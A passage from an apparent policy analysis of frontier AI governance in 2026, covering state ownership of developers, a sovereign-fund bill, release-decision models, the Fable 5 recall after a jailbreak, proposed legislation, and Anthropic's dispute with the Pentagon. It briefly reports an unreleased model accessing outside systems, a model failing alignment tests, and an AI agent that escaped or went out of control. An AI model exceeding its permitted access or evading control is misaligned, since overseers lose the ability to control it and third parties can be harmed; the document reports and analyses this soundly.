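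The earlier testing example gives a rough idea of how much a stake might distort decisions. A month's delay cost the developer $50 million and prevented $200 million of expected harm. Let $\sigma$ be the state's share of the company, $c$ the cost of the delay, $pH$ the expected harm it prevents, and $m$ the weight that officials give to that harm, from 0 to 1. Leaving tax aside, officials prefer the delay when

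$$m\,pH > \sigma c.$$

If the state owns 5 per cent of the company, officials need to count only 1.25 per cent of the harm to justify the state's share of the lost sales, rising to 12.5 per cent if it owns half. The formula is an illustration and assumes that the state loses nothing beyond that share. Even a large stake therefore shouldn't stop a government that takes the danger moderately seriously from acting. It is more likely to sway officials who think the harm is speculative or expect it to arrive after they have left office.

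### Half the equity under a public commission

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. It would make AI companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue hand over half their equity. A company with other businesses would have to split them off, so that the fund owned only the AI part.

A commission of seven would manage the fund. The president would nominate its members from a list Congress provides, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. Besides a chair and vice chair, the commission would have one member each for labour, fund management, AI safety, privacy and public safety. It would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency.

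Those goals will often conflict. A model might be safe to release but put many people out of work, or be risky but essential to a company's solvency. The bill's summary does not rank the goals, so four commissioners could cite one of them to support or oppose almost any release. OpenAI's directors have much clearer instructions, at least on paper, because they may consider only the mission when they decide on safety.

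The government's voting power would depend on which shares the tax covers. Under the bill text from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, the Treasury must end up with 50 per cent of all equity interests, taken in proportion from each class. The table shows the result for Anthropic with and without counting the founders' joint share, which carries votes but no claim on profits, as an equity interest.

| Share of votes at Anthropic | Now | Tax takes half of every class | Tax leaves the founders' joint share alone |
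|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' joint share | 50.1% | 25.05% | 50.1% |
| Founders' own shares | 11.2% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Other shareholders | 38.7% | 19.35% | 19.35% |
| Public fund | 0 | 50.0% | 24.95% |

If the tax exempts the joint share, the fund would own half of Anthropic's profits, but the founders could still outvote it every time. If the tax applies to the joint share, the founders' share of the votes falls from 50.1 per cent to about 25 per cent, and the fund holds exactly half. The fund could then block a proposal but would be one vote short of passing one alone.

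The fund could often pass proposals too. Routine decisions need a majority of the votes present at the meeting, so the fund's half would be enough if some other shareholders didn't vote. Mergers and changes to the company's charter need a majority of all votes, so the fund could block them alone but would need at least one ally to pass them.

The tax might also take half of the trust's special power to choose directors. The trust and the commission could then deadlock over those seats. Under Delaware law, directors stay in office until someone replaces them, so a deadlock would leave the existing directors in place.

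Shareholders elect directors and approve mergers and charter changes, but they don't vote on whether to release a model. The board runs the company and usually leaves product decisions to managers. Sanders nevertheless says the fund would let the government "block decisions that hurt our citizens". Sanders's *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* also promises the government equal representation on each board. The later summary of the bill leaves this out, although IANS (2026) reports that congressional researchers read the bill as giving the government some board representation.

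Even with half the seats on a board, the fund's directors might not be able to stop a release. An evenly split board cannot approve anything contested, so they could block a budget or a plan to raise money. But if the chief executive already has authority to release models, the board needs a majority to take it away. The commission could therefore block funding for a developer's next model more easily than it could stop the release of a finished one. Congress could fix this by adding a veto over releases to the bill, but the government could have such a veto without owning any shares.

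Any directors the commission put on a board would also owe their duty to the company and all its shareholders, unless Congress changed that rule. A director who opposed a profitable model solely to protect jobs would have a weak legal defence at an ordinary company like Google, but at Anthropic could cite directors' duty to balance shareholders' interests with others. A president could also weaken the fund by not nominating any commissioners, as happened with the nuclear weapons safety board.

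### Whether the annual payment rewards speed

The fund would pay out 5 per cent of its market value each year. At an estimated value of $7 trillion, that is $350 billion, or about $1,000 for every American. The fund could not sell its shares, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, so the money would have to come from the companies' dividends. Sanders acknowledged that many of the companies aren't profitable.

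Because dividends go to all shareholders in proportion to their shares, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in total for the fund to receive its $350 billion. Anthropic's share of the total, based on its expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, would be $75 billion a year. Its revenue in the year to September 2026 was $35 billion, according to thezvi, which is less than half of that. If some companies paid nothing, the others would have to pay more. The companies do not seem able to pay the full amount for now.

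A commission short of dividends would have a reason to favour quick releases, particularly since financial solvency is one of its goals. The formula weakens this incentive a little, because if a delay lowered the fund's value by 10 per cent, the required payment would also fall by 10 per cent. But people would notice receiving $900 instead of $1,000, and might blame whoever had caused the delay.

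This pressure could be strong, judging by Alaska, which pays residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the payment roughly in half to help close a budget gap. Two years later Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after campaigning for full payments. But other issues mattered in that election, and Alaskans were used to the money, while the AI payment would be new.

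Large dividends could also slow developers down, because a company can't spend that money on chips. But it might cut safety research first if its managers thought that would hurt sales less. On balance, the payment probably discourages delay, mostly through politics, since the bill doesn't require the commission to maximise the fund's value. The fund would hold shares in every large developer, which would at least reduce its interest in which one won the race.

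### A fund kept at a distance

The separate, passive fund that Kalash proposes would avoid most of these conflicts. It would hold shares in a developer and either take no board seats or give them to independent directors with a narrow financial mandate. The developer would get no exemption from competition law, product liability or safety rules, no preference in government purchasing, and no guarantee of rescue. If the developer had received public money or computing power, the state could require it to deposit safety documents with a third party in case it failed.

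Such a fund would do almost nothing for safety by itself. Its independent directors might even make a board less cautious, because they would have a narrow financial mandate to seek returns. At OpenAI they would have to ignore that mandate on safety questions. Kalash's answer is to put safety in laws that apply to every company and are enforced by independent regulators and courts. The proposal therefore depends on how strong those laws are.

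Critics also doubt that a government shareholder would remain passive. Dolan notes the fear that state ownership would politicise decisions about AI and expose taxpayers to losses. Trump has said he should have asked for more of Intel, so a small stake may grow. Kalash shares some of these worries and warns that companies might offer a stake in return for political leniency. OpenAI's reported offer, which aimed to ease tensions with its regulators, looks uncomfortably close to such an exchange.

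Norway's fund, worth more than $2 trillion, is the usual example of a state investor that keeps out of politics. It holds small stakes in thousands of companies and sells some of them on ethical grounds. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended these sales while it reviewed the rules, after the finance minister warned that the rules could force the fund to sell its shares in the largest technology companies. Parliament made this change to avoid losing the investments, even though the fund had not tried to control the companies.

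## Who decides when a model is released

A chief executive, a regulator and a government minister could agree on what a model's test results mean and still make different release decisions, because each gets credit for a different part of the model's benefits and blame for a different part of its harm.

### A decision rule

Let $B$ be the benefit that a release would bring to everyone, $H$ the harm if it went badly wrong, and $p$ the chance that it would. Whoever decides counts a share $v$ of the benefit and a share $a$ of the harm, and releases the model when

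$$vB > p\,aH.$$

Suppose the benefit is 10 and the harm 1,000, in billions of dollars. Society counts all of both. A private firm keeps a third of the benefit and bears a tenth of the harm. A regulator gets credit for only a tenth of the benefit, since few customers thank an official for a new product, but takes the blame for all of the harm. (The figures are invented.)

| Who decides | Highest chance of harm they accept | Choice at a 2% chance | Choice at a 0.5% chance |
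|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 1% | Hold (10 against 20) | Release (10 against 5) |
| Private firm | 3.3% | Release (3.3 against 2) | Release (3.3 against 0.5) |
| Regulator | 0.1% | Hold (1 against 20) | Hold (1 against 5) |

The firm releases a model with a 2 per cent chance of harm, even though this leaves society 10 worse off on average, while the regulator blocks one with a 0.5 per cent chance of harm that would have left society 5 better off on average.

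Making the firm pay for all the harm would make it too cautious. A firm that keeps a third of the benefit would then hold back any model with more than a 0.33 per cent chance of harm. It would choose correctly if it paid for only a third of the harm.

Whether the firm or the regulator should have the final say depends on how dangerous models usually are. Suppose models' chances of causing harm are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. With these numbers, the firm's decisions do at least as much good as the regulator's if the maximum is below about 1.9 per cent, and the regulator's do more good if it is higher. So two people who agree about everyone's incentives could still disagree about who should decide, because one expects models to be more dangerous than the other does.

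Economists have long argued that drug regulators are too cautious, because the public notices patients harmed by a bad drug but rarely notices patients who died waiting for a good one. Regulators can also be too lenient, as the Federal Aviation Administration was with the Boeing 737 MAX. A regulator captured by the firms it oversees would weigh benefits and harms much as they do.

The rule also affects how useful a safety test is, because a test only improves decisions if whoever decides is willing to act on the result. Suppose a model's chance of harm is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2 per cent, and testing would show which. Society should pay for the test, because it would want the model released at 0.5 per cent and held at 2 per cent. But the firm in the example would release the model either way, and the regulator would block it either way, so the test would not change what either of them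 does.

### Using a model without releasing it

A state that owns a developer has a third option, which is to use the model itself and release nothing. Suppose this use is worth 2 to the state and carries a 0.1 per cent chance of the same harm. If the state's officials get the same credit and blame as the regulator, they value their own use at 2 minus 1, or 1. If a public release carries a 0.5 per cent chance of harm, they value it at 1 minus 5, or −4. So they will keep the model for the government, although releasing it would leave society 5 better off. If the chance of harm from a public release is 2 per cent, keeping the model for the government is the right choice for society too, provided the state uses it well.

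A state can get some of this without owning an AI company. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cites reports from June 2026 that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers at the National Security Agency (NSA) to work on offensive cyber operations. Private developers can also benefit from a model without releasing it, by using it to build the next one.

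Releasing a model only to selected users, as Anthropic did with Mythos, may bring a good part of the benefit at much lower risk. Most of the 2026 disputes were about who should get access and when.

### Models that companies held back

By the decision rule, a private owner should sometimes release models that society would rather hold. In 2026 private owners held back several:

- Anthropic first offered Mythos, in a version called Mythos Preview, only to selected users.
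- In August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was strengthening its safeguards after an unreleased model had accessed outside systems.
- In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.
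- In November Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, attributes this caution to commercial self-interest. In a September post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes, he argued that developers face huge liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack, and that customers already avoid unpredictable models. In the example, the firm would hold back the 2 per cent model once it expected to bear more than a sixth of the harm, so Sacks could be right even if companies aren't especially public-spirited.

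These cases don't show that private owners usually make the right decision, because outsiders hear about models that companies withhold but can't easily identify released models that a company should have withheld.

Anthropic's training delay also shows how little a company can achieve alone. Amodei called the six weeks Anthropic is giving up "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Rivals keep working during the delay, and Anthropic's own smaller-scale research will make up for part of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*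 (2026).

### The executive order of 2 June

The US government's main attempt to involve itself in release decisions before a crisis was White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary system with three parts:

- A developer can ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using a classified test of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.
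- The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
- The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

The test covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the system. The government also gets access early, since trusted partners normally get a model before the public does. Officials could be among the first outsiders to use a powerful new model.

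Trump had cancelled an earlier version in May, saying it could hurt American competitiveness. That draft allowed up to 90 days of access, but some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that Sacks secured the 30-day limit and kept the system voluntary. He and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, also pushed for the clause that rules out mandatory licensing.

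A developer that stays out of the system faces no penalty. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advise companies in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that staying out may make it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners themselves. Amodei thought the order was too weak. On 10 June he called for mandatory testing that would also cover biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

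The licensing clause protects developers less than it seems to. It only prevents officials from using that section of the order to create a licensing system. Another clause leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and the company gave it to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and was available to everyone. Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on those safeguards in the month before the launch, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped test them.

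On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export-control law to order Anthropic to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality quickly, so it shut both models down for all customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

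The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. The administration said it feared that hostile users could jailbreak the models, or get round their safeguards. It had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers jailbroke Fable 5. Its letter to Anthropic gave no details of the danger, and on the night of the order the company said officials had described the evidence to it only verbally.

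Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and said it had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The company later tested this claim and reported that several weaker models, including some from competitors, could do everything in Amazon's report. Anthropic warned that a general standard of recalling models over such findings would stop nearly all new releases.

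In the decision rule, $p$ should be the extra chance of harm that a release creates, beyond what people can already do with other tools. If Anthropic's account is right, the jailbreak added almost nothing to $p$ and the recall was a mistake. Anthropic's account is much more detailed than the government's, but Anthropic had a lot of money at stake and chose what to publish. The government may also have had intelligence that it couldn't share. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

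Outsiders also disagreed about the government's motives, partly because the order came during a long dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, who couldn't tell whether officials were punishing Anthropic or were simply very worried about national security. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus thought the company had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its model was. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) says Amodei had also reportedly resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily.

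The shutdown froze developers' automated work halfway through, and companies rushed to switch to competing models, including cheaper Chinese ones, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Recalling a model is usually more disruptive than delaying its release, because customers have already built it into their work. This is a reason to settle disputes before release, but the jailbreak came to light only after Fable's launch, even though the government had taken part in testing its safeguards.

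On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 still needed approval from the Pentagon and the NSA. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide the next day.

By then Anthropic had added a safeguard that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. The company made four commitments to the government:

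- to give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to provide staff to help with testing;
- to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- to set up teams and provide computing power for joint research;
- to work towards a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

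Anthropic had already been working with the government on testing for nearly two years, so some of these commitments were not new. But the first commitment is close to what the June order had asked developers to do voluntarily, and other developers would have noticed that Anthropic made it while restoring a product that officials had taken offline.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for scoring jailbreaks. It would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use. With an agreed scale, both sides could have argued in more specific terms in June.

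OpenAI had a milder experience. The administration allowed it to begin a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, but the company complained that this kind of government access process shouldn't become the long-term default. Both OpenAI and Anthropic asked for a fixed procedure instead of case-by-case decisions. Anthropic also said the government should have the power to block unsafe releases, under a law with a transparent and fair process.

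### Amodei's proposals for a law

In September 2026 Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for developers to slow down so that safety work could keep up. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. On 30 November Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined what a federal law might contain. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists five elements, which would apply only to frontier developers:

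1. **Risk assessments.** A developer would assess each new frontier model when it begins training it or using it internally, and would report serious incidents.
2. **Outside testing.** Government agencies or licensed private testers would examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, rather like bank supervisors.
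4. **A wait before a stronger model helps build the next.** For 60 to 90 days, a developer could use a much more capable model for safety work but not to advance its next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. **Limits tied to safety.** An agency such as CAISI would set capability thresholds, and a developer could not train or deploy a model beyond them unless its safety had improved to match. Amodei proposes no specific values.

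States could pass stricter laws, and obeying the federal law would not protect a company from lawsuits.

Most existing rules focus on release, but the waiting period limits what a developer does with a model in private. It targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors with little or no human involvement. The longer a model helps with research before anyone understands it well, the more its faults could affect the next one. Anthropic now applies a 14-day wait to its new frontier models. A legally required wait would need to cover customers too, since a rival developer could otherwise subscribe to the new model and use it for its own research.

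On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested a different limit. Developers would agree on how much smarter than humans AI may become, and prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Neither plan is close to becoming law. But before the November elections, senators from both parties were negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge its decisions in federal court, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026).

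### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture". He argued that testing and audits are fixed costs, which a large company with one family of models can afford but a business making many small custom models can't. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a developer that earned $50 billion, and all the revenue of one that earned $50 million. (The cost is invented.)

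Amodei's exemption for smaller companies addresses much of this, but not all. A company about to reach the frontier would suddenly face the full cost of complying, which could protect the existing leaders from their most serious challengers. Regulators would also have to decide whether a small company's modified version of a frontier model counts as a new frontier model. Exempting it has risks too, especially if anyone can download the model and strip its safeguards, which is what some AI safety advocates worry about most.

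Sacks also objects to delay. In August he compared an earlier proposal for government testing to the queue at a vehicle licensing office, and said aviation and drug regulators take years to approve new products, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). A drug can stay useful for decades, so a year's wait loses a small part of its benefit. If a better AI model arrives six months after the last one, a one-month review could eliminate a sixth of the older model's benefit and a six-month review nearly all of it. An AI regulator would have to work much faster than a drug regulator to do as little damage, and it would probably have less reliable tests.

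He proposes instead that Anthropic and OpenAI slow down on their own, since he thinks they hold a duopoly at the frontier. This assumes that other developers wouldn't catch up, which looks doubtful because Google released four frontier versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November.

Sacks's most persuasive argument may be that officials with power over releases would demand changes to what models say about contested subjects. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei wrote pages about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. The Fable 5 order gives these worries some support, because officials took a product offline without publicly explaining the danger. But they did it under existing law, so rejecting Amodei's plan wouldn't remove that power. Sacks himself defended the order the day after it came. A law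 that required published reasons and allowed appeals might leave officials with less freedom than they have now.

Other critics think the plan is too weak. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants an early pause and an international agreement. Amodei rejects a pause as unworkable and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

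The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but doubts that its tests and audits would force companies to change. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he points out that the major developers already test their models and that a company could write one risk report to satisfy the law while relying on a different one internally. He also says that evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI haven't received the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Regulators with the power to block a model could insist on better access if they were willing to use that power.

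### Which outcomes ownership would have changed

A state owner would probably have withheld Mythos Preview from the public too, but it might have chosen different users. Project Glasswing included foreign partners, but when the government partly restored access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, it approved only American organisations. Anthropic was still negotiating over the others four days later. A state owner might also have kept the model for its own intelligence agencies and told nobody that it existed.

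There is less reason to expect that state ownership would have changed the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. A state laboratory could have run the same alignment tests and got the same bad results. Its managers might have found it easier to shelve the model without sales to lose, but harder if a president had promised a launch date or feared a Chinese breakthrough.

Under state ownership, the release of Fable 5 would probably have gone very differently. Uneasy officials could have stopped the launch, sparing customers the sudden shutdown, or withdrawn the model later with a phone call instead of export-control law. As a private company, its developer was able to refuse a request to withdraw the model, comply with an order under protest, and publish its own account of the evidence. The managers of a state laboratory would have risked their jobs by doing the same. Ownership would have let the government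 act sooner if the danger was real, but if the order was a mistake, it would have silenced the people with the best information and the strongest reason to object.

Partial ownership would have mattered less. A golden share with a veto over releases could have stopped the launch on 9 June, but it wouldn't have allowed a recall on 12 June unless its terms also covered recalls. A passive 5 per cent stake would have given the government no new power over Fable. The stake would have been worth about $48 billion at Anthropic's valuation in May, so if the order had lowered that valuation by a tenth, the government would have lost nearly $5 billion on paper. The risk of such a loss might have made officials more careful about the evidence, or more reluctant to act on good evidence.

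The government stopped one company's model and limited the release of another's without owning a stake in either company. It had less control over what happened inside the companies. The June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using Fable 5, but it did not stop the company's American researchers from using the model to help build its successor. A state owner or a regulator with the powers Amodei proposes could have stopped them.

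## Who answers to the public

Private and state owners will both get some decisions wrong. When they do, the public needs a way to find out what happened and hold someone responsible. Nationalisation would strengthen some ways of doing this and weaken others.

| Channel | Private developer with few rules | Regulated developer | State-owned developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | Voters can only choose lawmakers who might pass rules | Voters can also replace officials who enforce the rules | Voters can replace the president who controls it |
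| Legislative inquiry | Lawmakers can summon executives | Lawmakers can also question the regulator | Lawmakers also set its budget, but officials may classify the answers |
| Courts | People it harms can sue | The state can also sue to enforce the rules | People can sue only as far as Congress allows |
| Freedom of information | Does not apply | Covers some of what the developer files with the regulator | Applies, except to secrets |
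| Press | Staff who leak risk their jobs | Staff may have some legal protection | Staff who leak classified information risk prison |
| Shareholders | Can sell, sue and sometimes replace directors | The same | None, apart from the state |
| Customers | Can switch to a rival | The same | Can switch if a rival exists, but still pay through taxes |

State ownership looks strongest in the first row. Americans could vote out a president who ran a national laboratory badly, but they have no such vote over Sam Altman at OpenAI. However, presidential elections come only once every four years, and voters also have to weigh the economy, immigration and other issues. They can also only punish failures they hear about, so elections depend on the other channels working.

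Congress would have more power over a state laboratory than over a company, because it could cut the laboratory's budget. But officials may hide information from Congress, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with its reactor cooling tests. If an official ignores a subpoena, Congress normally relies on the Justice Department to prosecute, and that department answers to the same president as the laboratory would.

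The Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies and companies the government controls. If a journalist asked OpenAI for its records of the Hugging Face attack, the company could ignore the request. A nationalised laboratory would normally have 20 working days to respond, and the journalist could sue if it refused. But the Act exempts properly classified information, so its value would depend on how much of the laboratory's work the government classified.

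### Suing the federal government

Under the doctrine of sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the United States without its consent. Congress gave partial consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which lets people claim compensation when a federal employee's negligence harms them. Claimants get no jury or punitive damages, and they can't claim for injuries suffered abroad. A French hospital that lost patient records because a federal laboratory's AI agent went out of control would have no claim under the Act, though it could try to sue if the developer were private.

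The Act also has a discretionary-function exception, which protects policy judgements even when officials make them badly. Courts first ask whether a rule required the employee to act in a specific way. If the employee broke such a rule, the exception doesn't apply. If there was no such rule, courts ask whether the decision was of a kind that could involve social, economic or political policy. If so, the government is immune.

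Two Supreme Court cases show the difference. In 1947 fertiliser from a government programme exploded aboard a ship at Texas City, in a disaster that killed more than 500 people. In *Dalehite v. United States* (1953), the court held that the government owed the victims nothing, because officials had used their discretion in planning how to make and ship the fertiliser. Congress later chose to pay compensation. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the court let a family sue the government after their baby caught polio from a vaccine, because regulators had allegedly licensed the vaccine without test data that their rules required.

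A state laboratory that released a model after inconclusive tests would probably have the protection the government had in *Dalehite*, but one that skipped a test required by law would be in a position more like that of the regulators in *Berkovitz*. A laboratory that wrote its own rules would therefore have a legal reason to keep them vague, much as private developers have under California's SB 53.

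A claim that gets past immunity can still fail for lack of evidence. The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence if disclosing it would endanger national security, and courts sometimes dismiss a whole case as a result. The leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), began when a military aircraft crashed while testing secret equipment. Widows of three civilians aboard asked for the accident report, and the Supreme Court let the air force withhold it even though no judge had read it. The report, made public decades later, described maintenance failures and revealed very little about the equipment.

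Earlier, $a$ stood for the share of harm that a developer ends up paying for. A company's assets limit $a$, while immunity and secrecy limit it for the state. Suppose courts would hear 30 per cent of claims against a state laboratory, and secrecy would defeat half of those. The state would then pay for at most 15 per cent of the harm. A company worth $100 billion, if courts held it fully liable, would pay a larger share than that for any accident costing less than about $670 billion. Above that, the state would pay more. (The percentages are invented.)

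Whether people can sue a state developer depends heavily on its legal form. In *Thacker v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (2019), a man injured when his boat hit a power line sued the federal power company. The Supreme Court held that the discretionary-function exception, which bars some suits against the government, did not protect the company because Congress had given it the power to "sue and be sued". Congress could set up a state AI company the same way. Private developers can also gain some of the government's protection. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a contractor that builds military equipment to the government's precise specifications can often avoid liability for a faulty design.

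### What the states' suits against OpenAI can do

Several state attorneys general, including California's, sued OpenAI in 2026. California's case over the Hugging Face attack relies on a subpoena, nuisance law, consumer law and the threat of penalties.

If OpenAI had been a federal laboratory, California would have lost most of these tools. Federal officials can generally refuse a state's subpoena, and a state can't enforce its own law against a federal body unless Congress agrees. California probably couldn't have collected penalties either. In *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), the Supreme Court stopped Ohio from collecting fines for past pollution at a federal uranium plant because Congress had not clearly consented to them. Congress changed the hazardous-waste law later that year to allow such fines, and it could do the same for AI.

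California could still ask a federal court to review some of the laboratory's decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act. That law lets courts cancel agency decisions that are unlawful or arbitrary, but not award damages.

Voters elect the attorney general in most states, including California, so these suits also give them some indirect influence over a developer. Elected prosecutors may choose popular targets, and OpenAI makes roughly this complaint when it says California has singled it out. The California case is weeks old, and nobody knows yet whether century-old nuisance law applies to an escaped AI agent.

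### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows what a private company can do when it disagrees with the government. American defence and intelligence agencies began using its Claude models in 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic's terms for military users always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and relied on the contract alone to enforce these limits. The Pentagon still gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

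That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and on lethal decisions. Amodei argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal decisions. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

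On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats implied that the company was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with it, even business unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day, the Pentagon official who had written the case against Anthropic emailed Amodei about a new contract and said "we are very close here".

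Hegseth had acted under two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge his actions in separate courts, and it filed both cases on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures that month and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law in that case concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin held that Anthropic didn't meet the definition. Restoring the measures would have cost the company billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

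The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military supplies during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September.

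The laws' wording explains much of the difference between the rulings. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* notes that the law in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever the motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" and "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions.

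The courts also emphasised different facts. Lin relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic can't alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each model first. The appeals court was more worried about limits that Anthropic might train into a model before delivery. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Both accounts can be true. The second is more worrying if the Pentagon's tests would miss such a limit, and testers often miss things in frontier models.

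Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. In her dissent, she argued that Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, and that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

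The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but Lin's injunction still blocks the wider measures. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

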